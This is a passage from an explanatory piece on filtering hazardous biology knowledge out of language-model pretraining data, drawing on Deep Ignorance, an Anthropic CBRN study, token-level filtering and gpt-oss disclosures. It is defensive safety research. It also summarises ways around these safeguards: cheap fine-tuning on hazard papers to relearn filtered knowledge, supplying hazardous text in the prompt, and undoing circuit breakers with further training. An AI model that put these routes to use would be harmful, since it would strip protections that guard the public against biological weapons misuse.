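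A filter could also lower scores by removing quizzes, which would leave the model less familiar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by further training both the unfiltered model and the model from the milder filter on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points on the robust version, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The cost in general knowledge was small. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strict filter and by 0.1 with the milder one. If the whole 1.7-point fall had come from MMLU's ten biomedical subjects, though, they would have lost about 10 points each:

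1.7 × 57 / 10 ≈ 9.7

The filter used in the annealing stage seems to matter most for MMLU. The two models that had only the keyword list at that stage each scored 43.2%, and the two that also had the classifier scored 44.8% and 43.9%. Each row describes a single training run, so chance could explain part of this difference. For example, the high average in the third row comes mostly from one reading test on which scores moved by up to 10 points for unrelated reasons.

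These results also give a rough check on how much hazardous knowledge a quality filter might add. The keyword list caught 98.2% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. If it did equally well on the training text, it reduced exposure by a factor of about 55, or 10^1.74. The score fell by 7.6 points on the robust version of the test and by 12.9 on the full version, which is 4 to 7 points for each tenfold change in exposure. At that rate, doubling exposure would add only 1 to 2 points, slightly less than the estimates based on quiz questions and scholarly references. This figure could be too low, because a score can't fall much below the guessing rate however much text a filter removes.

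### What the filters discarded

The keyword list missed very little, but many of the documents it flagged were harmless. On a test set of expert-labelled papers and their rewritten versions, 58% of the flagged documents contained proxy knowledge. The figure dropped to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added web pages. It is probably lower still in real training text, where hazardous documents are much rarer.

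News about COVID-19 was a common source of mistakes. One discarded DCLM page reported that oil prices had steadied despite fears about a new variant, and one discarded Wikipedia article described a college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. The filter also removed a text about monitoring droughts. These examples all come from the milder filter, so the classifier had also rejected them. Its cutoff was 0.0105, so even a low score was enough for rejection.

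Most of the documents the filters removed from the annealing stage were scientific papers. Examples include a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease and a study of molecules in the blood of people with hepatitis B. Both would be useful to a doctor, and neither looks like a step towards a weapon. Most of the StackExchange documents they removed also seem to have been harmless, and the two versions of the filter disagreed about many of them.

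O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge these errors. They preferred to remove too much text because they wanted to find out whether filtering could work at all. They looked at only a few examples from each source and did not measure the error rate on the training text itself.

Such errors do more damage in a quality-filtered corpus, because every harmless paper that a keyword filter deletes from the DCLM text had already passed a demanding selection.

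### Ways to restore the knowledge

To test whether filtered models could still use hazardous knowledge supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well when they had the abstract.

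Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, partly closes this gap by training a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. Models trained this way had trouble answering even when the abstract contained the answer. However, this effect quickly disappeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The two methods therefore protect against different things, and a model can have both. Neither method alone nor the two combined withstood an attacker who trained the model on hazardous papers and also supplied the relevant text.

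Anyone who downloads a model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on 305 million tokens of biothreat proxy papers over 10,000 steps. They found that the filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that the computing for such an attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models costs less than $100, and it found that filtered protein models also relearn cheaply.

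O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would find the necessary text harder to obtain than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make and contain only proxy knowledge, so text with truly dangerous details should be scarcer. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. An attacker who already had a complete collection of such text would also have less use for the model.

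### Choosing a cutoff

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment on hazardous text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a group of subjects known as CBRN. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document for harmfulness, removed those above a cutoff, and trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered text. At the cutoff they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. As a share of the margin over guessing, this is

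(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The same calculation gives 42% for O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter on the robust questions. But the two figures don't show which filter is better, because Chen and colleagues' baseline model was much less knowledgeable and their questions covered more than biology. They also didn't publish the size of their model or the share of text they removed.

The experiment is most useful for showing how performance losses grow as the cutoff gets stricter. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code held up well. An overly strict filter mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology, as measured by MMLU questions. At the cutoff the researchers selected, the drop on those questions was not significant.

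The study also tested six ways of detecting harmful text. Showing each document to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules worked best, with an F1 of 0.96 on test documents. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the study used the small model first and tried Claude as a second reviewer. The model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

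The test documents may have been misleading because they were written by language models and differ from real web pages. Li and colleagues similarly found in their work on DCLM that the filter that agreed best with human raters did not produce the best models. A filter's score on labelled examples is therefore weak evidence of how it will affect a model trained on the filtered data, whether the filter selects for quality or screens out hazardous content.

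### The order of the filters

If both filters have fixed cutoffs, their order does not change which pages remain, because a page must pass both. The order does affect the total compute used, so it makes sense to start with the filter that needs less compute per page.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier only on the flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, which took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train the model. Running it on all of them would have taken roughly 2.6%. Running it on everything before DCLM's quality classifier made its cut would have taken about ten times as much again, or a quarter of the training computation, assuming that documents are about the same length at each step. With the order they used, all of the filtering, including building the classifier, took less than 1% of the training computation.

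The order of the quality and hazard filters can change the result if the quality filter keeps a fixed percentage of pages. Suppose a developer wants the best 100 of 1,000 pages, and 10 of the best 100 are hazardous. If the quality filter runs first, the hazard filter leaves 90 pages. If the hazard filter runs first, the quality filter still selects 100, including 10 from just below the original cutoff. These replacements may not be on the same subject as the pages removed.

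### Replacing the text

A developer who removes hazardous papers without replacing them also reduces the share of science in the corpus. To prevent this in the annealing stage, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents removed by the milder filter with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. These documents used much of the same vocabulary, so they were a closer substitute than random web pages. The model trained on them had almost the same MMLU score as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it did no better on WMDP-Bio than the model trained with the strict filter.

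This is the best available evidence that a developer can keep a corpus rich in biology while making it less hazardous. But it comes from one model, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train a matching model without the replacements, so the improvement over the strict filter could come from the replacements, the classifier's more selective removals, or chance.

Chen and colleagues also kept the amount of text constant by drawing their filtered corpus from a larger pool. This does not control for subject, because the share of biology falls if a filter removes mostly biology and ordinary documents replace what it removed.

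O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, hoping that a model trained on them would learn wrong answers. Training on the altered papers did not suppress the knowledge any better than filtering alone, and the models' scores rose on several tests. They suspect that the altered papers still taught the models what biology writing looks like, which helped the models guess.

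### Removing passages instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages. The story about oil prices contained only a few words about a virus, but the filter deleted all of it. A filter that works on single tokens could delete only those words.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering on FineWeb-Edu. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. The goal was to keep a model from learning medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology. They counted MMLU's virology section as medicine.

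They chose FineWeb-Edu because, in early experiments, even their largest models did poorly on biomedical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb, so there was little knowledge to remove. FineWeb-Edu had enough biomedical text for the models to score reasonably well. This is relevant to whether educational filtering adds biomedical knowledge, though they mention it only in passing and give no figures. It is consistent with the large rise in health and science text that Wettig and colleagues measured.

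A small classifier labeled the tokens using the words on both sides, because "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program. The experiments then tested two treatments. In the first, sentences stay intact and the model still reads the medical tokens, but it isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford compared token filters and document filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, the token filters did less damage to biology. They expressed the effect on their largest models as a slowdown:

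slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

The slowdown is C_filtered / C_unfiltered, where C_filtered is the computation used to train the filtered model and C_unfiltered is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medical text. It was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens. The model trained with token replacement therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew.

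The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores outside biology and medicine did not fall. Biology scores fell slightly even with token filtering, so the method reduces but does not eliminate the harm to neighbouring subjects.

When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, the models with token filtering answered rather than declining, though they scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another gave a fluent answer saying that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A member of the public could easily believe the second answer, so a developer who removes a subject also needs to teach the model to decline questions about it.

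Token filtering seems to make it easier to teach a model to refuse only questions in the filtered domain. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer general requests normally. The model whose medical tokens they had replaced refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The model with document filtering refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

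This worked only for medicine as a whole. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing text on infectious disease from text on neurology, because they had learned so little about either. A developer who wanted a model to explain vaccines but decline questions about a narrow part of virology would therefore have to leave enough virology in the corpus for the model to distinguish the two.

No published experiment applies token filtering to hazardous biology at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*. Medicine is in one respect easier to filter than hazardous virology, because it is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, while hazardous virology is a small part of a field whose harmless parts use the same words. The text that a token filter leaves in place may also reveal what the missing passage was about.

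### Caps on topics

A simpler option is to limit how much biology enters the corpus, whether or not it is hazardous. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, two models it released for download in August 2025. The company roughly halved several biology-related datasets in the pretraining mix, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

A cut of that size would roughly cancel FineWeb-Edu's enrichment of health text, but only about half of its enrichment of science text. The effect on a model's knowledge would probably be small. If doubling exposure adds 1 to 3 points of recall, halving it should remove about as much.

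A cap also affects rare and common facts differently. If a developer deletes half of the documents at random, the chance that at least one document with a given fact survives is

1 − 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of documents that contain the fact. A fact in ten documents is almost certain to survive, but a fact in only one has an even chance of disappearing. Basic facts about viruses therefore remain, and some specialist ones go. But the cap removes a specialist fact about treatment as readily as one about weapons.

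A cap needs only a topic label, so the developer doesn't have to decide which documents are dangerous or keep a list of hazardous terms secret. Judging by Wettig and colleagues' optimised mix, the overall MMLU score might hardly change.

### A safety score beside the quality score

Developers can also score each page for safety and quality at the same time. Li and colleagues did this for CuraWeb, using a single small model to rate every document for safety and eight kinds of quality and to assign its topic. They then dropped any document that fell below the cutoff for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which reduced the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

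The safety score wouldn't catch hazardous biology. Its rubric covers drugs, gambling, pornography, violence and illegal trade, but doesn't mention dangerous science. A clear and accurate paper on a dangerous virus would probably count as safe and also score well for knowledge and reasoning. The final sampling step would then make the paper more likely to enter the corpus. The structure is still useful, because a developer could add a hazard score to the same model with little extra work.

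Filtering out offensive text also seems to affect models differently from filtering out hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other researchers trained models without toxic text, some became easier to prompt into bad behaviour. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain dangerous science, and that those facts come from a small number of documents. A model can be rude without such facts, and may need to have seen rudeness to avoid it. If they are right, we can't infer much about one kind of filter from results on the other.

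### What developers disclose

OpenAI used both a cap and a hazard filter for gpt-oss. The online version of the *gpt-oss* model card describes training text that emphasised science, technology, engineering and mathematics, along with code and general knowledge. OpenAI removed harmful content from this text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o.

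The card doesn't specify how much text the filters removed or how that affected the models' knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several other developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how they found it, or how they checked the results. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She said companies avoid such details because of competition and copyright risks.

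Chen and colleagues' study is more informative than a model card, but it describes an experiment, not the training of a particular Claude model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies' filters remove 1% of their biology text or half of it, or whether quality filters had raised the amount beforehand.

### An example with two thresholds

A small invented example shows what each approach gives up. Suppose that 750 pages about viruses have an educational score of at least 3. Of these, 700 are harmless and 50 contain hazardous detail. A hazard classifier, which makes mistakes, gives them these scores:

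| Hazard score | Harmless pages | Hazardous pages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 120 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 15 |
| Above 0.8 | 20 | 25 |

Suppose also that 250 of the harmless pages and 5 of the hazardous ones have an educational score of at least 4. The developer could then choose among these rules:

| Rule | Harmless pages kept | Hazardous pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Quality at least 3 | 700 | 50 |
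| Quality at least 3, hazard below 0.8 | 680 | 25 |
| Quality at least 3, hazard below 0.5 | 620 | 10 |
| Quality at least 3, hazard below 0.2 | 500 | 2 |
| Quality at least 4, no hazard filter | 250 | 5 |
| Quality at least 3, half of all pages deleted at random | 350 | 25 |

A hazard cutoff of 0.8 removes half of the hazardous pages and 20 harmless ones. The random cap removes just as many hazardous pages but also removes 350 harmless ones. Raising the quality threshold to 4 is also wasteful, because it discards university-level biology of every kind.

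Lowering the hazard cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5 removes 4 harmless pages for every hazardous one, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 15. The right cutoff depends partly on how much damage one hazardous page could do, which the scores don't measure. It also depends on how many pages repeat the same dangerous fact, because removing half of them may achieve little if there are many.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter deletes 120 pages, of which 80 are harmless. The developer could replace the deleted pages with harmless virology pages that scored just under 3, which would restore the amount of virology but slightly lower its quality. Or the developer could delete only the suspicious passages. If these made up a tenth of each flagged page, the corpus would lose the equivalent of 12 pages instead of 120.

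It would be a mistake to merge the two scores into one. Suppose the developer keeps a page if

quality − 2 × hazard ≥ 3

and uses a rubric that lets advanced pages score 5. An excellent specialist page with a hazard score of 0.9 gets 3.2 and stays. A plain school lesson with a quality score of 3 and a hazard score of 0.1 gets 2.8 and goes. With a combined score, good writing can make up for dangerous content. Separate thresholds prevent that, because a page has to pass both.

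With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier in this example discards two harmless pages for every hazardous one, while the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used discards about eight on DCLM text. A strict filter therefore removes most of this harmless biology because the filter is crude, and a better classifier could keep much of it.
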